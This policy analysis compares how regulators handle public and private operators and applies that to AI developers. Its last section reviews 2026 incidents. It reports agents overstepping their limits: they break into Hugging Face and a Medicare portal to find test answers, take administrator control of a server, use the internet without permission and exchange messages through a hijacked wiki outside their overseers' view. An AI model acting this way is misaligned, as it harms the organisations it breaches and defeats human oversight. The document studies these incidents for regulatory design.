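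A private company that dislikes a regulator's order can obey it, lobby against it or sue. A public operator can also appeal to its own minister, who sits in the same government as the regulator's minister. The operator's minister has good reasons to take its side, because the cost of compliance comes out of the ministry's budget and a finding of fault embarrasses the ministry. In the US, the operator's allies may be in Congress. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative and court decisions over whether its Tellico Dam complied with environmental law, and Congress then exempted the dam. Wilson and Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation may have to favour leaving day-to-day management in private hands.

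Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, add that there is no real hierarchy among US federal agencies. The president can order one to obey another, but doing so hurts him politically each time, so he rarely does it. Officials also seem to sympathise with one another. In several interviews, federal officials referred to a different agency as "we" or "us".

### Public and private operators under the same rules

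Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, turned the argument into a testable theory, in which an operator complies if compliance costs less than a violation. The cost of a violation depends on the chance of a penalty, the size of the penalty, the chance of getting it overturned and the damage to the operator's business. Most of these factors make a violation less costly for a public manager, who must also win political support for the money that compliance requires.

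Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) A private operator that skips it has a 50% chance of a $15 million fine, gets one fine in ten overturned and loses $5 million of business. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × $15 million + $5 million, or $11.75 million, so it complies. A public operator has a 40% chance of the same fine, gets four in ten overturned and loses only $1 million of business. Its expected loss is $4.6 million, so it skips the measure. The fine would have to exceed $37.5 million to make the public operator comply, and taxpayers would pay any fine it received.

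The US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act apply to both public and private operators. Konisky and Teodoro followed 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities (89% public) from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for past violations, facility size, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
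|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
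| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These differences are modest in absolute terms. The 9% and 20% gaps in air compliance are each about one percentage point, because most plants and hospitals comply in most years. The compliance gap was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included every type of facility that must report under the Clean Air Act. The evidence that regulators go easier on public operators is weaker still, because it rests mainly on air pollution fines. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky called the results "pretty good evidence", which is fair for the violations but a little too strong for the penalties.

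The gap in monitoring violations is the most relevant to AI. A utility commits a monitoring violation when it fails to test its water on time, report a problem or tell the public. Konisky and Teodoro regard these violations as a better sign of how well a utility is managed than health violations, which can result from a dirty river. Reporting an AI incident is a similar duty, and it also depends on managers who may prefer to keep the incident secret.

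Davies and Probst had earlier found that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act, which covers discharges into rivers and lakes, but that private suppliers seemed to do worse on drinking water. The later study left out utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, which may explain why it found that public suppliers did worse. Public operators may also have harder jobs, because a city hospital or water utility often serves people whom no private company wants as customers. On Newswise, a site for university press releases, the researchers warned against treating privatisation as a simple solution.

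A sale allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can observe the same plant under two owners. From the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that the utilities kept. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the transferred reactors, contrary to some policymakers' fears that the new owners would cut corners. However, such events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. The transferred reactors also produced more electricity.

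Most of the sellers were already private companies, so although the sales are often described as privatisation, the study mainly tests the effect of market prices. Hausman suggests that an idle reactor cost its new owner a great deal of profit, whereas a utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose. After correcting what it identifies as problems of method and data in Hausman's study, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when it left out 2008 and 2009. The sales probably did no measurable harm, but it is unclear whether they improved safety.

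Hausman stresses that the profit motive worked only because a strong regulator could close an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs, and an AI developer running out of money would face a similar temptation. A more basic difference is that a reactor fault usually stops the reactor and costs its owner money at once, while a frontier model that breaks into someone else's computers can keep earning revenue for its developer until somebody intervenes.

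### State-owned companies and ministries in China

China's largest state-owned enterprises answer to the central government. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) documents how these companies defied environmental rules, often by ignoring guidelines and sometimes by causing serious pollution. Electricity generators and oil and gas companies were the worst offenders. Six companies accounted for 62% of the study's 2,370 reported violations, an average of almost 250 each.

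Power and oil companies of that size would have many violations under any owner, so the concentration doesn't show that state ownership made the difference. Showing that would require comparing them with private companies of similar size in the same industries, as Konisky and Teodoro did in the US. The Chinese evidence is more useful for showing that a company controlled by the central government can still resist that government's environmental officials.

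China's railway ministry had no separate regulator and approved its own equipment. On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou. The signals continued to show an occupied stretch of track as clear, and one high-speed train ran into another, killing 40 people. The government's investigation found serious design flaws in the equipment and criticised the ministry for approving it without a proper review.

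The team investigating the collision at first included railway officials. In August, after public protests, the State Council, China's cabinet, removed them. Outside agencies could not easily challenge the ministry, which was usually an advantage for it. By then this had become a problem for the whole government, because few people trusted the ministry's account of the causes.

In March 2013, the government abolished the railway ministry. A new state-owned company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains, and a National Railway Administration under the transport ministry took over safety regulation. But the former railway minister headed the company, which kept the rank of a ministry, while the new regulator ranked one level lower. Rank largely determines who can give orders to whom in this system, so the regulator began at a disadvantage. The government had cut train speeds and suspended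 new projects soon after the collision, so it is hard to attribute later improvements in safety to the reorganisation.

An AI ministry that trained its own frontier model and also investigated that model's failures would recreate the arrangement that existed before 2013. Moving the regulator to another ministry would help only if the regulator's orders were binding on the ministry that owned the model.

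### Levers over private AI developers

A government can influence a company in many ways besides safety rules. The table compares how strongly each usually works on a private AI developer and on a state-owned operator. These comparisons are judgements based on the evidence above and on how the powers work, since nobody has measured their strength for AI.

| Lever | Usually stronger over | What could reverse this |
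|---|---|---|
| Fines | Private developer | Revenue so large that the fine hardly matters |
| Court action and stop orders | Private developer | A judge who suspends the order |
| Appointing or dismissing managers | State-owned operator | Managers who outrank the regulator |
| Access to records | State-owned operator | A ministry that withholds them from the regulator |
| Recruiting experts | State-owned operator | Competitive pay at the regulator |
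| Limiting political influence | Neither | Strict rules on lobbying, or on ministers' intervention |
| Preventing relocation | State-owned operator | A home market too valuable to leave |
| Withholding government contracts | Private developer | Dependence on a single supplier |

A fine on a private developer takes money from its owners, whereas a fine on a state-owned operator only moves money within the government. However, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that many companies have grown so large that penalties are little more than a routine expense. For a developer with $20 billion of annual revenue, a $10 million fine is less than five hours' revenue. Fines set as a share of revenue, or for each day a violation continues, would matter more. Developers that depend on investors may also fear losing access to customers more than losing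 cash.

The institute therefore prefers that regulators control entry to the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make drug companies comply largely because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. A regulator can also threaten to close a private company more credibly than a public one, since competitors can serve its customers. As Konisky and Teodoro observe, the US environmental regulator could hardly shut down the navy. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, closing one would be more disruptive than closing one of many drug companies, but far easier than closing a city's only water supplier.

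An American regulator can sue a private developer, but the Department of Justice has taken the position since the 1980s that one federal agency generally cannot sue another. Davies and Probst describe further protections for federal facilities. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not allowed states to fine these facilities for past breaches of two major pollution laws. In 1999, after an Army base in Alaska received a penalty, Alaska Senator Ted Stevens added a clause to a spending bill that barred the military from paying environmental penalties without Congress's specific approval.

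Private developers can contest a regulator's orders in court, which makes regulators less powerful than they appear. A government agency generally can't do this when another agency issues it an administrative order. The AI Now Institute explains that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, American judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An earlier decision requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress to make rules of great economic or political importance. Developers may also argue that compulsory disclosures about what their models will say violate their right to free speech.

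These rulings matter most for emergency orders, which fail in their purpose if a judge suspends them for six months. A law could reduce the risk by expressly authorizing the regulator to stop a model and specifying what evidence it needs and who can interpret unclear terms. The institute recommends such express authority for any new AI agency, but admits that courts could still decide that Congress had delegated too much.

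A government can dismiss the head of a state-owned company, but it can't dismiss the head of a private developer unless a law gives it that power. A law can also let it disqualify people from an industry, as the FDA does when it bars individuals from the drug industry for offences such as falsifying trial records. A safety manager at an AI company would probably worry more about losing a career than about a fine that the employer would pay. The power over appointments at state-owned companies is less useful for safety than it looks, because it usually belongs to a ministry that wants the company to meet production targets.

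A ministry that owns a company can demand any document from it, but a separate safety regulator does not automatically have the same right. After the Wenzhou train collision, workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, and public anger forced them to dig it up. The railway ministry had complete access to the evidence, but that did little to help anyone else check its conclusions.

A regulator of private companies usually depends on subpoenas and similar demands to get information. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection and competition agency, can also study an industry and obtain non-public information without suspecting any particular company of an offence. AI developers have legitimate trade secrets, such as their training methods, and a regulator that leaks them will receive less cooperation next time. But protecting those secrets is a better reason to limit what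 a regulator publishes than what it inspects. A law can require a developer to show an investigator the relevant logs and weights on the developer's own premises, so that no copy leaves the building.

State-owned operators often pay roughly what the government pays, so their engineers lose little by moving to a regulator. Frontier developers pay far more than any public agency. The AI Now Institute warns that officials may go easy on companies that could later employ them. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. The institute also recognises that strict limits on such moves can prevent agencies from hiring good people, which is consistent with the evidence on bank examiners.

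Industry fees would solve part of the staffing problem, but they could also change how a regulator judges its own success. Companies' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, according to one estimate the institute cites. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. An AI regulator funded on similar terms might come to measure itself by how quickly it grants approvals.

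**Lobbying.** Private companies can hire staff to follow every draft rule, contribute to political campaigns and ask friendly legislators to write to the regulator. Consumer groups can rarely match this. State-owned operators need lobbyists less, because ministers and local politicians who want to protect jobs can press the regulator for them. Konisky and Teodoro expect public operators to win more of their appeals, but most of the evidence for this comes from case studies such as the Tellico Dam. AI lobbying can look more influential than a telephone call between two ministers because the spending on it is large and visible.

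Politicians may have another reason to leave services in private hands. Teodoro, Zhang and Switzer argue in *Private Implementation of Public Policy* that governments can pursue a policy while private companies take the political blame for it. If a government requires AI developers to keep an emergency team on duty day and night, customers pay through higher prices and are likely to blame the developer. A state-owned developer would need to ask the legislature for the money. Strict rules are therefore easier to pass when they apply to private developers, whether or not the rules are worth the cost.

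Unlike a railway, an AI developer can move its headquarters to another country, train its next model elsewhere or delay a release in a country whose rules it dislikes. Moving is still difficult, because developers need large data centres, specialised staff and customers in rich countries. A rule that applies to every model sold in a large market is much harder to avoid by moving than one that applies only to companies with headquarters in one state. The developer's home government also has other tools, such as the export controls that the US applied to Anthropic in 2026.

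**Government contracts.** A government that buys AI can require safety measures as a condition of purchase. In the United States, for example, cloud services must pass a federal security review before they can hold federal data. But the same contracts can weaken regulation if the government comes to depend on the supplier. If a tax authority, a public hospital system and an army all used one developer's model, each would have a reason to oppose an order to switch it off, much as a ministry protects an operator it owns.

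A private developer can thus gain some of the political protection of a state-owned enterprise while its profits remain private. Governments can limit this by keeping a second supplier ready and testing whether essential services can run without the first. The regulator could also let a few critical users keep using the system for a fixed period after a stop order, so that their needs do not become a reason to let everyone else continue.

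### How divided authority fails under each kind of ownership

These differences suggest that when authority is divided, a private developer may choose the more lenient agency, while a state-owned operator may rely on a ministry that can block any agency from acting.

Suppose two agencies judge independently whether a dangerous model needs a fix, and one would require it in 70% of cases and the other in 50%. If each can enforce its own decision, the model gets fixed in 85% of cases. But if a private developer can learn both decisions and choose which to follow, it will make the fix only when both agencies require it. That happens in 35% of cases, half as often as if the stricter agency decided alone.

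If the developer instead belongs to the state and its ministry blocks 60% of orders, the stricter agency alone would get the model fixed in 28% of cases, and the two agencies together in 34%. Removing the ministry's power to block orders would help much more than adding a second agency, raising the stricter agency's figure from 28% to 70%. Regulating a state-owned developer therefore requires a regulator whose orders a ministry cannot block, while for a private developer the requirement is a rule that prevents it from choosing its regulator.

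Other industries provide reasonable evidence for both mechanisms. American banks could change regulators and tended to get better ratings when they did. The Tennessee Valley Authority and China's state-owned energy companies benefited from political protection. But none of these cases compares private and state-owned companies under the same divided system, so they don't show how much either mechanism depends on ownership.

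Governments can also protect private companies from regulation. State bank examiners were more lenient with private banks when local unemployment was high. In China, local governments have often shielded polluters that provided jobs and tax revenue. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?* studied a reform that moved control of local environmental enforcement to a higher level of government. Pollution fell, which the study attributes to less local protectionism rather than to better resources for local enforcement. The reform also aimed to give local offices more money or capacity, but the study found that it did not necessarily do so.

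This result is encouraging for advocates of central AI regulation. Centralisation helps when a company's protector is a local government that loses its influence over enforcement, but the central government can also protect companies, as it does China's largest state-owned enterprises. Private developers tend to have more freedom to choose between agencies, while state-owned developers tend to have more dependable protectors, though a sufficiently important private company may have both.

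Political protection can also weaken with time. An environmental official told Davies and Probst that 10 or 15 years earlier, the defence and energy departments had routinely refused to accept that waste rules applied to them, but had since mostly stopped. Legal duties and years of public pressure may have reduced their resistance. That process is too slow for AI incidents, and paying for cleanup can take even longer. In 1995, a federal group estimated that cleaning up the government's most contaminated sites would cost $234 billion to $389 billion over 75 years.

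### Private oversight bodies that developers may join

Since most developers are private, a government could offer them an incentive to accept supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers' safety practices. Developers that voluntarily joined one of these bodies and met its standard would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by users who misuse their models. Other laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

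Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that thresholds based on training computation missed some of the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He would therefore have the bodies oversee whole companies, including the models they use only internally. A shared oversight body could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly.

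The government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Some US bills would use licensed verifiers in a similar way. Ball argues that nobody yet knows which approach to governing frontier AI will work, so governments should try several at once. This argument for redundancy differs from Landau's because its purpose is to discover better methods rather than to catch another agency's mistakes.

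Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion because a customer misused its model. Protection would be worth about $100 million a year, so the developer would pay $40 million for certification. If courts rarely held developers responsible for their customers' actions, and the chance were only 0.2%, protection would be worth $10 million and the developer would stay out. The proposal to shield certified developers from part of their liability therefore depends on a credible threat of liability for those who do not join.

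This exchange could leave some victims without compensation. A person who loses her savings to a fraudster using an AI model may be unable to recover them from the fraudster, and under Ball's proposal she could not recover them in tort from a certified developer either. Supporters can reply that certification might prevent more fraud than lawsuits do, since lawsuits come after the harm, but nobody knows whether that is true for AI. A government could require developers to pay into a compensation fund in exchange for protection from tort liability, which would reduce victims' losses without exposing any single developer to an unpredictable judgment.

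Competition between the oversight bodies could also lower standards, since each might be lenient to keep its paying members. American bank regulators had a similar incentive. The AI Now Institute, discussing outside auditors generally, warns that consulting firms often work for a regulator and the companies it regulates at the same time. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. For these to work, the government would need enough experts of its own to recognise a lax body before an incident exposed it, which brings back the staffing problem that private oversight was partly meant to solve.

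The protection also covers only misuse by users. A developer could still be sued if its model escaped control without anyone's encouragement, or if its model was stolen and did harm, unless the law counted the thief as a user. This limit is sensible, because developers should keep a strong reason to prevent the failures that only they can prevent. But a private certificate cannot replace an emergency order. A public body would still need the power to stop a model, including one whose developer had never joined the scheme.

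A state-owned developer would gain little from such a bargain. It might already be immune from many lawsuits, and the treasury would pay for any that succeeded. A government would need to influence the developer through budgets, appointments and independent inspection instead.

### Companies between private and state control

The distinction between private and state-owned companies is less clear in practice. Many of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, are private, but the state has influence over them that the US government normally lacks over American companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. The state gains hardly any profit from such a small stake, but it gains information and a voice inside the company, which are usually associated with state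 ownership.

Private ownership has not protected these companies from severe penalties. Also in 2021, China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. The fine fits Wilson and Rachal's argument that governments find it easier to discipline private companies, and contrasts with the difficulty environmental officials had with state-owned energy companies. But a single competition case is weak evidence of how China would treat a safety incident. If officials saw a private developer as crucial to competition with the US, they might protect it as carefully as they would a state-owned enterprise.

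Governments also develop models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained the Falcon models. If such an institute trained a frontier model, its safety regulator would need legal access to its records and the power to stop the model without permission from the ministry that funded it. A private contractor may also run a system that belongs to a public body, and each can then blame the other for an incident unless the contract and the law specify who must report it.

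Tepco's case is some evidence that a regulator can be strict with a state-controlled company. The government controlled Tepco throughout the Nuclear Regulation Authority's ban on moving fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and, as owner, bore much of the cost. The authority had independent commissioners and the legal power to keep a plant closed, and the public remembered Fukushima. Without the commissioners' independence and that legal power, the government's financial interest in reopening the plant would probably have had more influence.

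## Which authorities acted in the AI incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Police agencies, legislators and one national government responded, but in the best-documented case the developer stopped the models on its own initiative.

The two cases with the firmest dates both involve OpenAI. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases, the agents were looking for answers to test questions, and OpenAI had not intended them to break in anywhere.

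| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies it | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| First notice to a public body | By 16 July (day 5), from Hugging Face | 10 September (day 83), from OpenAI |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face (day 5), 21 July by OpenAI (day 10) | 24 September (day 97) |
| First known official action | By 31 July (day 20), a request for a briefing from members of Congress | 11 September (day 84), checks by the agency that runs Medicare |

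The Medicare dates are in Australian eastern time, so some reports date that breach to 18 June.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself in the week of 13 July. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. Hugging Face could not tell them which developer to question, because it had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was behind the attack.

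On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about agents' activity inside its own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and by 20 July the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the link the next day.

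A public body that received reports from both companies might have connected the reports sooner, but would have saved only a few days. Preventing the break-in would have required someone to act on earlier warnings, which Axios summarises in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

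The first of these warnings came 46 days before the break-in. A legal duty to report near misses might have helped, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the warnings as near misses. Staff who saw no need to stop a test on 27 June would probably have seen no need to report it to a regulator. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate how significant the agents' messages in early July were. A clear trigger for reporting, such as any unauthorised internet access by an agent under test, would depend less on the company's judgement.

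The length of the reporting deadline also matters. If a 15-day deadline like California's had run from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began.

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family. A public stop order issued on 20 July would have had the same problem, because OpenAI needed nine days to find every version still in use. An agency with emergency powers would therefore need developers to keep a current list of which models are running and where.

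The main outside investigation was also private. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Fortune (2026), their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June and OpenAI's response after the break-in.

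The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's audit. Their findings may still be accurate, but an accident investigation body would have chosen which period to examine and obtained the records for it. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can let an American company keep some findings confidential.

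An agency that investigates a similar break-in will need a capable AI model that it can run itself. When Hugging Face submitted the attacker's commands to commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and the credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems.

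### The Medicare portal

The Australian government's internal response is unusually well documented. On 23 November, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the response day by day.

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

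OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message about 35 hours later, during what they call a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking it properly on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day.

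The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in the government. The announcement came 14 days after the email. If OpenAI's staff noticed the breach before they recorded it, the company knew about it for more than 29 days before telling the government.

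Divided authority can explain at most the nine days the news took to reach the centre of government, and probably less. Services Australia spent the first five days finding the email and confirming that the problem was real, which any agency would have had to do. The rest of the government learned of it four days later. The email described the problem as a security vulnerability, so the staff who received it treated it like an ordinary report of a software flaw. A duty officer for AI incidents might instead have asked whether the same agent had entered other government systems.

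Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a similar explanation. He testified that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The company could decide when the government heard about the incident, and potentially when the public did.

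After the announcement, the government set up a task force and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government site.

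According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the task force would also consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but such crimes usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to prove if an agent broke in without anyone telling it to. Most evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew would be in the United States, so Australian investigators would need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities.

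A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who is in another country. Kwon attended in Altman's place and apologised. He said OpenAI had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to do so even with partial information.

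Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. This is probably the most important testimony for designing a regulator. The victim in the Medicare case noticed nothing for almost three months, and only the developer's records could show what had happened. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim detected the attack and called the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

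Kwon said that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. He attributed this to real-time monitoring, which now raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. OpenAI improved without a new legal duty, but by then a prime minister had publicly criticised the company and it expected to face questions in parliament. A less prominent developer might not feel the same pressure.

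By December, the main political result was a plan for national AI laws. In *Press conference*, Prime Minister Albanese announced that he and the state leaders had agreed to work on the laws, which the federal parliament would pass early the next year. The government was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome this requirement.

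### Breaches by other developers' models

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the earliest breach happened in April, the disclosure came 91 to 120 days later. In a letter asking the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings on both companies' incidents, Representative Casar's office said that Anthropic failed to detect the attacks for months. It is unclear whether Anthropic told a public body before it told the public.

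A Google model also entered three companies' systems during a test in May. It is unclear when Google discovered this and when it informed any authority, so it is also unclear whether detection or reporting caused more delay.

Another incident shows why it can be hard to decide who should report. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for cybersecurity risks. Irregular had invented a target for the model to attack, but the target's name happened to match that of a real website. The test was also connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real site.

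The evaluator had set up the test, so a law that required only developers to report might leave the company that knew most about the error with no duty to tell anyone. Requiring both companies to report would produce some duplication, but this is a minor drawback if each report identifies the other company. A public agency that tests models could make the same mistake as Irregular, and if it did, it should not investigate itself.

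The disclosures came close together partly because developers began searching for incidents after the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, but only a few of those incidents are publicly known. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, and a company that searches thoroughly may look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

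The average published delay is also likely to be too short. Suppose that ten breaches occur in June, and developers find five of them after two months and the other five after a year. In September, the average delay among known cases would be two months, but the true average would be seven. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, so it may still add cases with much longer delays than the Medicare breach.

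A public agency could hardly carry out such searches by itself. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget of up to $10 million would last less than 20 days. A regulator would have to require developers to search their own records, and then check samples of the results itself.

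### Questions from Congress and regulators

Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, but none had a clear claim to lead. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote on 31 July. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, they asked why OpenAI had not identified the activity sooner and requested a briefing as soon as possible.

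Representative Greg Casar and colleagues wrote a letter calling for hearings, a full investigation and federal safety rules. OpenAI answered Casar's questions on 31 August, but his office called the answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs he requested. OpenAI had instead referred him to its published reports, a conference presentation and the work of METR and Redwood.

On 9 September, two senators sent Altman separate letters. Richard Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on the outside investigators, among other matters, and set a deadline of 24 September, according to TechSpot. Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. He accused OpenAI of being reckless to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour, Deccan Chronicle reports.

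*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley also asked Altman who would be liable when AI "goes rogue". A court or legislature has to decide that, though a company can offer an opinion.

This burst of activity fits the prediction that authorities will compete for a widely reported case. Nobody in Congress is known to have asked about the alerts of May and June before the break-in made them newsworthy. The letters overlapped, so OpenAI could answer similar questions by pointing to the same published material. But the overlap also had some value. Blumenthal, for example, wrote about the limits on the outside audit, which OpenAI had little reason to emphasise.

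A company does not have to answer a letter from a member of Congress. A committee can issue a subpoena, but its chair usually has much more influence over that decision than a member of the minority party. If the company defies the subpoena, Congress may have to ask prosecutors or a court to enforce it. An inquiry can make evidence public and lead to new laws, but it cannot stop a model or impose a fine.

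Law enforcement agencies have stronger means of obtaining records, but their work is less visible. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment on the Hugging Face incident. The Bureau often declines to discuss possible investigations, so its silence is weak evidence of whether one existed. If one did, its first official action may have come before the letter of 31 July.

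The Federal Trade Commission could also demand records. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating the industry. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face. The timing of the investigation is therefore not evidence of how quickly the FTC reacts to an incident.

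The FTC's general authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. It is better suited to cases against a developer that made false safety promises than one whose model broke into another company's systems during a test. The agency would normally need a settlement, an administrative case or a court order to restrict a model, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair practices.

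No US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), but the EU AI Act may have. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a separate incident, in which agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met its deadline. Publishing the date of each report would let them check without revealing trade secrets or security flaws.

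The table lists the authorities that responded to the two OpenAI break-ins and the German wiki incident, or that were already investigating the industry. The limits in the last column follow from each body's general powers.

| Authority | Action | Basis of its power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed law enforcement agencies | Received Hugging Face's report | Criminal law on computer intrusion | Cannot set safety rules for developers |
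| House cybersecurity subcommittee leaders | Requested a briefing | Congressional oversight | A letter does not compel a reply |
| Representative Casar and colleagues | Requested logs and hearings | Congressional oversight | Individual members cannot issue subpoenas |
| Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Set deadlines for answers and documents | Congressional oversight | Cannot fine a developer or stop a model |
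| Federal Trade Commission | Investigated the industry | Law on unfair or deceptive practices | Slow route to restricting a model |
| European Commission | Received a report on the German wiki | EU AI Act | Depends on the developer to detect the incident |
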